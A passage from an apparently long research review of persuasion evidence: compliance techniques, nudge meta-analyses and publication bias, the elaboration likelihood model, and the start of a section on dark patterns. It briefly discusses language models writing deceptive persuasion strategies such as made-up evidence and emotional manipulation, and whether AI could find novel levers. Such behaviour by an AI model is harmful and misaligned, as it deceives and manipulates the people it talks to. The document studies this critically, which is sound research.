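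The team included this step because a list based only on existing theory could miss strategies unique to language models. But the experts then kept a candidate only if it appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, the three classical means of persuasion, and also falsified, concealed or blurred information. This rule would have removed any strategy that fitted none of the classical categories. After further merging, they had eight strategies, including made-up evidence, emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms and misuse of authority. The team tested the strategies on readers only after settling the list, so the list describes what models write when they are free to deceive, whether or not it works. Each argument was also only about 250 words long, so none could show a strategy that takes weeks.

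Rhoads and Cialdini's defence of the six principles gives a reason to doubt that many powerful levers remain undiscovered. Salespeople, fund-raisers and campaigners have long searched for them, with their incomes at stake. But their search favours methods that a person can notice, remember and teach, and that work on many different customers. A system tuned on millions of conversations might find methods they could easily miss, such as one that works only on a narrow type of person or one that depends on a pattern too complicated to put into words.

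Many levers that seemed new would probably be familiar ones used more effectively. For example, a chatbot that remembers every conversation and never gets tired creates a situation that no human persuader could, but it may still rely on liking and persistence. It would then add a new situation but no new mechanism.

To show that a surprisingly effective AI message used a new lever, researchers would have to test it on new people, because a search through thousands of messages will turn up some that look good by luck. They would also have to compare it with strong messages that use known techniques and contain the same facts, and check that it still works without any flattery, urgency or appeal to authority. Even then, the lever might be a known one described differently. The most informative test would be to give the message to people who reliably resist the known techniques. If they yielded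 to it about as often as everyone else, their defences would not cover it, and the message would be using a separate lever in the sense the argument requires.

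## How reliably influence techniques work

The earlier calculations assumed, for illustration, that each lever had a 10% chance of working. Whether at least one lever works on almost anyone depends on the real chances. Researchers have spent decades measuring the effects of techniques people use to influence one another. Most have small average effects, and the effects vary so much between settings that a technique that works in one may fail or backfire in another.

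### Why a good average can mislead

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each covered one choice in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or make a threat sound worse. Together they included 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies compared how two versions of a message affected people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

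O'Keefe and Hoeken express each difference as a correlation, r, where 0 means that the two versions did equally well. If the groups are the same size and about half of all participants agree, an r of 0.10 means that 55% agree after one version and 45% after the other. An r of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The median of the average effects for the 30 choices was 0.10.

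An average effect comes with two different kinds of uncertainty. A confidence interval shows where the true average probably lies. A prediction interval shows where the result of the next study or campaign will probably fall. In simplified form, the 95% intervals are

confidence interval = M ± 2 × SE

prediction interval = M ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

Here M is the average effect, SE is the uncertainty about that average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. More studies shrink SE and so narrow the confidence interval, but they don't shrink τ, because the technique really works better in some places than in others.

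In 48 comparisons of strong threats with weak ones, the strong threats were more persuasive by an average r of 0.10 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18). But the prediction interval runs from −0.40 to 0.55, so in the next campaign a strong threat could do far better or far worse than a weak one. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the strong threat would be more persuasive only about two times in three.

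For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects. The two exceptions were the most dependable choices. One was "disrupt-then-reframe", in which a seller says something odd, such as giving a price in pennies, and then immediately adds a reason to buy. Its average r was 0.29, but this comes from only 14 comparisons with 1,106 people. The other was giving people more evidence, with an average r of 0.23.

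The direction of an effect usually remains uncertain even when researchers specify the audience or situation. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 cases with one condition specified and 214 with two. The prediction interval included both positive and negative effects in 90 of the 93 and 211 of the 214. Printed stories, for instance, beat other printed formats by an average of 0.055, but the interval went down to −0.127. Most of the conditions were easy to code from a research report, and O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler ones might predict more.

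Even a very large average effect can hide wide variation. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to ask patients what they want from their treatment. The nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four on average. The prediction interval ran from cutting the odds by almost two thirds to multiplying them by 47.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's review shows that the choice of technique usually matters less than a persuader might hope, and that nobody can reliably predict which choice will be better. It does not show that persuasion is weak, because every effect in it is a difference between two messages, and both may have persuaded people well.

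### Getting people to say yes

Compliance techniques try to get a person to agree to a request, so they are closer than most message choices to the single-flaw argument's idea of a lever. The Boy Scout used one of them, the door-in-the-face technique, when he sold Cialdini chocolate bars after failing to sell him a circus ticket. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports an average r of 0.14 for agreeing to the request, across 89 comparisons, and 0.08 for carrying it out, across 53. An earlier review, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found 0.126 for agreeing. Its figure for carrying out the request, 0.052, was too small to distinguish from zero.

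Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the original experiment on the technique (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, 1975) and in 2021 reported similar rates of compliance. Their further analyses supported the explanation that people comply because they feel obliged to return a concession, according to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. Most findings in psychology have a worse record. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* calculates that replication projects have reproduced an average of 36.7% of the effects they tested, though the projects did not choose those effects at random.

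In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader starts with a small request that almost anyone would grant, then makes a larger one. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person or someone new made it. People agreed to the larger request more often than a control group did in three of the four combinations. The exception was when the same person made the larger request immediately.

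A small act of support can make people less likely to help later. Someone who has worn a ribbon or liked a post may feel that they have done their part, an effect researchers call slacktivism. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* notes that studies have not consistently reproduced the commitment effect behind the foot-in-the-door technique. The outcome depends on whether people feel free to refuse, how demanding the request is, and how long the persuader waits before asking again.

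Some of the gentlest techniques work well. Telling people they are free to refuse had an average effect of r = 0.18 across 42 comparisons with 22,233 people, and the prediction interval extended only slightly below zero. This fits the evidence that pressure provokes resistance. Another technique is to make an unusual request, such as asking a stranger for 37 cents instead of "some change". *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* found an average effect of r = 0.27 across 17 comparisons, with larger effects for smaller amounts, for requests that included a reason, and in France.

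For small favours, a 10% chance that any one technique works is a reasonable guess. If about half of people would agree anyway, the door-in-the-face technique gets around 14 more people per hundred to agree and around 8 more to do the favour. But few of these experiments asked for anything that would seriously harm the person who agreed, so the estimate may not hold when the request is for someone's savings rather than a few coins.

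### Social proof and missing studies

A social-norms message tells people what others do or approve of, for example that six million people have already attended a health check. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 randomised studies of such messages, covering 85,759 people. The messages encouraged people to eat better, drink less, get vaccinated and so on. On average they improved behaviour by 0.14 standard deviations.

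That average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successful studies and not unsuccessful ones. Suppose a message has no effect and twenty teams each test it on a small group. One or two teams will probably see a clear improvement by chance. If only those teams publish, a meta-analysis of the published studies will show an improvement that the message did not cause.

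The results of small studies vary more by chance, so a small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance. If small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, unsuccessful small studies are probably missing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues adjusted for this with robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many models of how studies might have gone missing and gives more weight to those that match the data. The adjustment reduced the average effect from 0.14 to 0.01.

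Although the correction brought the average effect close to zero, the effects still had a standard deviation of 0.17 between studies, which implies that most would fall between about −0.3 and 0.3. None of the factors the team examined explained the differences, including the type of message, how people received it, the behaviour it targeted and the audience. One study with a large and precise effect (0.99) tested a state-wide media campaign about alcohol that lasted 15 months, longer than any other intervention in the review. One study isn't enough to show that persistence was the cause, but most of the others tested a single message or letter, so the review provides little evidence about persuaders who keep trying.

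Estimated effects have also shrunk in research on the environment. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to make households greener without paying them. The average improvement was 0.09 standard deviations before correction and zero after. The effect of comparing people with their neighbours fell from 0.08 to 0.01. The effect of asking people to make a commitment fell from 0.43 to 0.09, with very wide uncertainty because there were only ten estimates.

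These corrections can go too far. Small studies sometimes find larger effects for a good reason, such as a researcher visiting each household in person instead of sending a letter. Hardaker and colleagues ran an analysis that left out models that treat the size of a study as a warning sign, and used only models in which results go missing because of what they show. The average effect was then 0.06, and the data were inconclusive about whether there was an effect at all. O'Keefe and Hoeken made no such corrections, and they warn that their small averages may still be too high.

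### Fear

Fear appeals describe a danger and tell people how to avoid it. The best-known meta-analysis of them, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, compared frightening messages with less frightening ones for some control groups and with no message for others. Its results help show whether a fear appeal works better than doing something else or nothing, but they cannot isolate the effect of fear, because a frightening message also contains information and advice. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore used a different meta-analysis, which compared strong threats only with weak ones. The 0.10 average and the very wide prediction interval given above come from that second meta-analysis.

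Describing a threat as more severe had a smaller average effect (r = 0.12) than convincing people that the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out (r = 0.20 for each). Fraudsters seem to have learned this too. The invented message from Daniel at the bank mentions a theft but also offers a safe account, which gives the frightened customer something easy to do.

### Fatigue

The main support for the idea that fatigue makes other influence techniques more effective came from research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that requires self-control and others do an easier one. Everyone then does a new task that also requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

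The published studies looked convincing for years. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which another team's correction for bias reduced to nearly zero. Twenty-three laboratories then ran the same experiment on 2,141 people. Participants did an easy or a difficult task involving the letter "e" and then had to respond quickly to conflicting information (Drummond and Philipp, 2017). The effect was trivial and not statistically significant.

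Defenders of ego depletion blamed the first task. In the original version, participants got used to crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to break the habit under more complicated rules, working from a page that was hard to read. In a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objects that the replication kept only the complicated rules. However, *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found no sign of ego depletion in the data from another large replication project, Many Labs 3. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues later ran another multi-site test, but Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that it did not settle the matter either.

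This research therefore doesn't support the earlier example, in which tiredness raised every lever's chance of working from 10% to 15%. But the replications measured things like reaction times, and nobody tried to persuade the participants of anything. Someone who has gone without sleep or listened to nagging all evening is also in a very different state from someone who has been crossing out letters.

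### Identity

One way to appeal to identity is moral reframing, or arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives responded better to a case for same-sex marriage built on loyalty and patriotism than to one built on fairness. The idea attracts persuaders because it suggests that almost any audience is open to almost any conclusion with the right words.

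O'Keefe and Hoeken's review includes cultural tailoring, in which a message draws on the deeper values of an audience's culture. Across 67 comparisons with 6,755 people, tailored messages were more persuasive than untailored ones by an average r of 0.07, with a prediction interval from −0.22 to 0.36. The average advantage is therefore small, and a tailored message may also fail to persuade or seem patronising.

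### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Reminders, simpler forms and automatic enrolment are all nudges. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies covering over two million people and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later given as 0.43. An effect of that size would make nudges stronger than nearly every technique discussed so far.

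Two groups of critics reanalysed the data within months. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced the average effect to 0.04. The effect of giving people information fell from 0.25 to zero. The effect of changing the structure of a choice, such as making one option easier to reach, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, though it was unclear whether any effect remained. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. It named defaults, where people get an option unless they decline it, as one of the few exceptions.

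Statistical corrections rely on assumptions about unpublished studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoided this problem because two American "nudge units" supplied the results of every trial they had run, successful or not. Most of the trials tested letters, emails or postcards from government agencies, such as one encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. In 26 comparable trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

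A typical group in the academic trials had 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A trial with groups of 484 can reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more. If the true effect were 1.4 points, such a trial would usually find nothing significant, and when it did, chance would have exaggerated the effect about threefold. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as those with one. In the final version of the study, also called *RCTs to scale* (2022), they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since academics used more personal contact.

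The 1.4-point figure greatly lowers the success rates predicted by the single-flaw argument. Ten independent techniques that each moved 1.4% of people would succeed with about 13% of them, and thirty would succeed with about 34%, compared with 65% and 96% if each technique had a 10% chance. A government letter is a weak form of persuasion, but it reaches people who have not volunteered for an experiment and who can throw it away.

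### Does an average near zero mean that nothing works?

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the critics' headline was misleading. The models behind the corrections assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve centres on zero, half of all nudges must push people the wrong way, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models account for this with a large number of unpublished negative results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. Replication Index analysed only the positive results, using a method that does not assume a bell curve, and estimated an average effect of 0.37, with a range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.60.

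The blog Data Colada calls such averages meaningless, even when corrected, because they combine results that have too little in common. One extreme result in the Mertens data supports this criticism. On days when a cafeteria served larger portions, customers ate more, by a reported 3.08 standard deviations. Replication Index explains that everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, which made the spread between people artificially small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. That is still large, but it came from putting more food on a plate, so a persuader can't learn from it what to say.

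Some techniques probably do work well, but it is hard to know which. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a review that combined 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The review found no reliable way to tell successful settings from unsuccessful ones, and rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses of 6,327 trials, including trials that paid people to change. The corrected average effect was 0.063, which is small but clearly above zero, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

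*Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that a nudge's success depends partly on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. Telling people about the nudge makes no difference to whether it works. Existing preferences also mattered in the petition experiments, where most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. If influence techniques mainly help people act on wishes they already have, a persuader who wants something the target opposes has fewer effective techniques than any list suggests.

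The strongest techniques also tend to be ones a speaker cannot use. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 estimates and not corrected for bias. Someone who controls a website or app can set the default, as experiments on manipulative interfaces show, but someone who only sends messages usually cannot.

The table brings these figures together. An r is worth about twice as many standard deviations.

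| Technique | Average effect | How much it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Door-in-the-face | r = 0.14 for saying yes, 0.08 for doing it | Stronger with students and when few people would agree anyway (for saying yes) |
| "But you are free to refuse" | r = 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | r = 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35, from few studies |
| More evidence instead of less | r = 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
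| Strong threat instead of weak | r = 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Cultural tailoring | r = 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Social-norms messages about health | 0.14 standard deviations; 0.01 corrected | About −0.3 to 0.3 after correction |
| Ego depletion (effect on self-control) | 0.62 standard deviations; near zero corrected | No significant effect across 23 laboratories |
| Nudges in published studies | 0.43 standard deviations; 0.04 corrected | About −0.5 to 0.6 after correction |
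| Nudges in government trials | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 in one unit's trials, 1.7 in the other's |

### Political campaigns

Election campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, while their opponents try to persuade the same people of the opposite. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, calls and letters to voters. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. They found effects when campaigns contacted people long before election day, but these faded. Contact could also work when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the opposing campaign had invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

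An advert could have an average effect of zero because it wins over some voters and repels just as many. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck looked for this in 2020, using 59 experiments in which 34,000 people saw advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. The effects were small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and early and late in the race, so the small averages did not come from large effects cancelling each other out.

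This counts against the premise that almost everyone is susceptible to at least one technique. But the results may not carry over to an obscure policy or a new product, because partisans have had years to make up their minds about famous candidates. Professionals also seem to be poor judges of which messages will work. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* reports a study in which political experts had limited ability to predict which messages would persuade, and only 53% of the practitioners surveyed said they often test messages rigorously. Grow Progress has a commercial interest in testing, but the finding matches the forecasts that DellaVigna and Linos collected. The median forecaster expected government nudges to add 4 points, almost three times the true figure, while people who worked on nudges came much closer with 1.95.

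### A persuader that can adapt

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fixed messages, where everyone in a group got the same letter, advertisement or script. A good salesperson would notice that the message was failing and try something else. The wide prediction intervals imply that the same technique sometimes works much better than its average, which may even help such a persuader.

A rough calculation shows how much a persuader could gain by knowing which technique will work best. Suppose the effects of different techniques follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.04, the corrected average for published nudges, and a standard deviation of 0.3, the same model's estimate according to Replication Index. A persuader who picks a technique at random gets 0.04 on average, while one who always picks the best of ten gets about 0.50, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the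 69th percentile. With the average and spread found by Kaiser and colleagues (0.063 and 0.129), the best of ten would give only 0.26.

Both figures assume perfect knowledge, and some of the spread is probably not real. Szaszi and colleagues suspect that publication bias creates much of the variation between nudge studies, and odd measurements like the one in the cafeteria add more. Many nudges also can't replace one another because they target different behaviors, such as how much people eat and whether they pay fines. However, the variation between studies only reflects differences between groups. Individuals within a group may vary more, and a persuader who talks to one person at a time could exploit that.

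Researchers have repeatedly failed to explain why techniques work in one place and not another. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who has to choose a message in advance, but it matters less to a system that can try a message, observe the response and adjust. AI systems may gain little from this ability, since Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailored or interactive AI messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. Still, conversation seems able to persuade more than a letter can. The petition chats raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, about fourteen times the average effect of a government nudge, although the participants were paid to take part.

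Small effects also add up. A message that costs almost nothing to send and changes the behavior of 1.4% of ten million people affects 140,000 of them, which could decide a close election or make a fraudster rich. O'Keefe and Hoeken make this point, as do Kaiser and colleagues. But the premise is that almost anybody can be moved. The other 9,860,000 people would act as they would have without the message, and the trials do not show whether a different one would have worked on them.

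## How personal involvement changes what persuades people

A persuasion technique may work in one place and fail in another because people pay different amounts of attention. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo present their model partly to explain such conflicting results, including cases in which citing an expert backfired.

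### Two routes to persuasion

Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. According to the model, people do this only if they are both motivated and able. Their motivation depends partly on how much the issue affects them and how much they enjoy thinking. Their ability depends on what they know, how clear the message is and whether anything is distracting them.

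Suppose a finance minister proposes a tax reform. A voter with the motivation and ability to assess it might recalculate last year's taxes under the new rules. Strong arguments will probably move this voter towards the proposal, while flimsy ones may increase the voter's opposition. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. A voter who lacks either motivation or ability takes the peripheral route and relies on a surface cue, such as the minister's reputation. If there is no cue, the voter's attitude doesn't change. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

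The same feature can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in the mountains and lists 20 reasons to buy the brand. Teenage smokers who want to look tough may treat the scenery as the information that matters. Teenagers who don't smoke may notice only that there are many reasons.

Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against later counterarguments. A persuader who relies on cues therefore has to keep repeating them or get people to act straight away.

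### The senior examination experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students thought they were rating the broadcast quality of recordings for campus radio. Each student heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

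- **Involvement.** Half the students read that the university was considering changes for the following year. The other half read that the changes would come in ten years, long after they had left.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version used statistics and other data, including evidence that such exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments and were equally long.
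- **Source.** The report came either from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
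| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 units, and the commission was more persuasive than the school class by only 0.1. Among students who would have left, the difference was 0.3 for argument strength and 0.7 for the source.

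Involvement didn't affect how many arguments students remembered, and those who remembered more were no more likely to agree. The involved students apparently judged the arguments more carefully rather than just taking in more of them.

Each group had about 18 students, so the individual averages are imprecise. Only two of the eight groups favoured the exam significantly more than students who had heard nothing, and both consisted of involved students who heard strong arguments. Uninvolved students were more favourable when the source was the prestigious commission than when it was the school class, but the experiment doesn't show that the commission changed their initial views. The experiment also didn't cleanly separate cues from arguments. Strong arguments raised the author's perceived qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while naming the commission instead of the school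 class as the source raised them only from 5.7 to 6.8.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in advertising in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Endorsements by sports celebrities mattered more when people had little reason to care about the product, while the quality of the arguments mattered more when they had more reason to care.

### Rival accounts of cues and arguments

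Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also distinguishes careful thinking from quick judgement, which uses rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right" or "I agree with people I like". Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. The number of arguments affected only the highly involved people, and the speaker's likability affected only the less involved.

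Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a message has many arguments without judging their quality. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for the senior exam. Students with little at stake found nine more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. For students with more at stake, extra arguments tended to help if they were strong and hurt if they were weak. This may explain some of the disagreement over how many arguments a persuader should use. It also raises the question of whether the large number of facts in an AI's messages acts partly as a cue.

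In Chaiken's model, people can use rules of thumb and careful thinking at the same time, and they stop once they feel confident enough. A trusted name may therefore affect how even an attentive reader interprets an ambiguous argument. Petty and Cacioppo also accept that careful thinking can be biased. A couple choosing their first mortgage will probably compare the banks fairly because they don't mind which one turns out best, whereas parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent strongly prefer one answer.

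In 1999 Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson proposed that persuasion involves only one process, in which people draw conclusions from evidence. "The author is an expert" and "the exam raised scores elsewhere" are both evidence. In the usual experiments, a short description of the source comes before long arguments, so people who make little effort use the description. Kruglanski and Thompson found that a long, complicated description of the source has more influence on involved people than on uninvolved people. On this view, a persuader who faces an inattentive audience needs evidence that is easy to take in, and a short, simple argument could work as well as the source's title.

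*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* also found that people treat the source as evidence. Its participants judged how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim. Both the reliability of the source and the quality of the argument affected their judgements, no matter how much thought the character gave to the message. But the participants were judging somebody else's beliefs, and people may not know what sways them when they are barely paying attention.

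### Distraction

In 1976 Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message while keeping track of Xs that flashed on a screen. Distraction made students agree more with weak arguments and less with strong ones. People who listen closely mostly think of objections to a weak case and points in favour of a strong one, and the flashing Xs interrupted both kinds of thought.

Distraction helps a persuader with a poor case and harms one with a good case. A fraudster might keep a customer talking while they type in payment details, but an honest adviser would do better to wait until they finish. Distraction strengthens only some persuasion techniques and weakens good arguments, whereas people who make the single-flaw argument expect tiredness to strengthen other techniques in general. Later research found that giving people more time to think can stop distraction from changing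 how much the strength of an argument matters.

### When caring makes people resist

The students in the exam experiment cared because the proposal might affect their degrees. People also care about issues such as abortion that may never affect them personally, and this kind of involvement affects persuasion differently. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and separated involvement through outcomes, where an issue affects a person's goals, from involvement through values. The table shows how much more or less persuaded the highly involved people were than the less involved ones, in standard deviations.

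| Kind of involvement | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Values | −0.28 | −0.58 |

People with outcomes at stake judged the arguments on their quality, while people with values at stake resisted both strong and weak ones, though they resisted strong ones less. Johnson and Eagly also identified a third kind of involvement, concern about the impression one's opinion will make on others. It slightly reduced persuasion whatever the quality of the arguments, but this estimate comes from only five studies. One of them was Chaiken's first experiment, in which the involved participants expected to discuss the issue later, so the classic tests of the two models used different kinds of involvement.

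The comparison between outcomes and values isn't entirely fair. The studies of values mostly used public controversies that people already knew about, whereas 16 of the 20 studies of outcomes used college issues, and 11 of those used the same one, a comprehensive exam. Prior knowledge may therefore explain part of the difference. In two experiments, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* found that involvement through outcomes made people more sensitive to argument strength only if they knew little about the topic.

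Many real decisions involve both outcomes and values. A plan to close a coal mine affects a miner's income and perhaps their sense of who they are. Johnson and Eagly suspect that in such cases the urge to defend one's values would overwhelm the more even-handed thinking. A later section discusses how people protect beliefs tied to their identity.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for the model depends to an uncomfortable degree on who collected it. Johnson and Eagly divided the studies of outcome-relevant involvement into those by Petty, Cacioppo and others linked to Ohio State University, and those by other researchers. In the Ohio State studies, involvement increased persuasion by strong arguments by 0.56 standard deviations and reduced persuasion by weak ones by 0.58. In the other studies, involvement increased persuasion by 0.14 for strong arguments and 0.01 for weak ones,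 and neither effect was clearly different from zero.

Ratings of the arguments suggested that the Ohio State group had not simply used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly mention that the group may have made people feel more involved or avoided publishing weaker findings, but they could not test either explanation properly. They also note that they had not set out to test the model, which would have required measuring the effect of argument strength at each level of involvement.

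Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported the model's predictions, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Direct replications have had mixed results. Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce a related finding, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then obtained the expected pattern with a revised procedure. The effect is probably real, but researchers may need favourable conditions to see it clearly.

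Another criticism is that the model is too hard to refute. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes an objection by Daniel O'Keefe, who points out that researchers define strong arguments by their effects. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments because students in a pretest had mostly favourable thoughts about them. If such an argument then failed to persuade attentive people, a defender of the model could always reply that it wasn't really strong. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken offer a partial remedy. They ask how desirable a policy's promised effects are and how probable the arguments make them seem, both of which researchers can specify before testing whether the arguments persuade anyone.

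The model also allows any variable to act as an argument, as a cue, or as something that changes how much or how fairly people think. Rhetorical questions, for example, made uninvolved people think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved people. Researchers can easily pick whichever role fits the result after an experiment. *The elaboration likelihood model*, a critical review, lists the model's descriptive nature among its major issues. The model can still fail a test if researchers choose the arguments and set the level of involvement in advance, but it would be less useful to a persuader trying to predict what will work on a particular stranger.

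The trade-off between arguments and cues is also in doubt. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff prefers the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental capacity expands when a task demands more. If so, someone who starts to concentrate might take in both the arguments and the cues.

### Not every lever is available at once

If the model is even roughly right, a persuader can't use both cues and arguments at full strength on the same person at once. Suppose a persuader has five cues and five good arguments, all independent. Each cue works on 15% of inattentive people and 3% of attentive ones, and each argument does the reverse. If all ten worked on 15% of people, the persuader would succeed with 80%. Because attention strengthens the arguments and weakens the cues, the persuader would succeed with only 62%, whether people are attentive or not.

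When a persuader has no good arguments, success depends much more on whether people are paying attention. The five cues alone would persuade 56% of inattentive people but only 14% of attentive ones. Paying attention is therefore another defence that weakens several cues at once.

This defence has two gaps. First, persuaders can often influence how much attention the target pays, for instance by hurrying or distracting them. Second, a strong argument in these experiments is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true. Petty and Cacioppo mention that researchers can always construct strong arguments for an experiment, by making up the information if necessary. A persuader willing to invent statistics can do the same, and an attentive listener who cannot check them may be more persuaded than an inattentive one.

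### A cookie banner, a vote and a pension transfer

Someone who sees a cookie banner usually wants to read the page behind it and has little reason to study the options. Cues should therefore matter more than arguments, and a bright "accept" button may be enough. The change in attitude doesn't have to last, because one click completes the decision. The single-flaw argument fits these conditions well, and experiments on manipulative interfaces measure the size of the effect.

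A single ballot rarely changes the voter's own circumstances, so people who care about an election often care because of their values. Those values should make them hard to persuade in a high-profile contest between two parties, which fits the tiny average effects of campaign advertising and canvassing. But many voters in a local race between little-known candidates have neither strong feelings nor much information, so a familiar name could decide their vote. A persuader may therefore have the best chance in the elections voters care about least, although rival candidates can use cues like name recognition too.

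A pension transfer can affect decades of income, so most savers have a strong motive to examine it. But many don't know enough to compare fees, guarantees and projected returns. Petty and Cacioppo expect people who are motivated but unable to judge the arguments to rely on cues, such as an adviser's title or a professional-looking brochure. High stakes alone therefore don't protect a saver. A saver who waits a week and shows the figures to an independent expert is much more likely to spot a bad offer, which gives a fraudster a good reason to set a deadline and ask for secrecy.

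## Manipulative interface design and small consumer decisions

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a cookie banner with a bright "accept" button and a barely visible way to refuse. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) applies it to interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into acting. If exploiting one weakness is ever enough to change a person's decision, it should be enough for quick decisions like these.

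### How four common designs work

A preselected default gives customers the company's preferred option unless they change it. An airline might tick the box for travel insurance in advance, so anyone who overlooks it buys the insurance. Others leave it ticked because they assume it is the normal choice.

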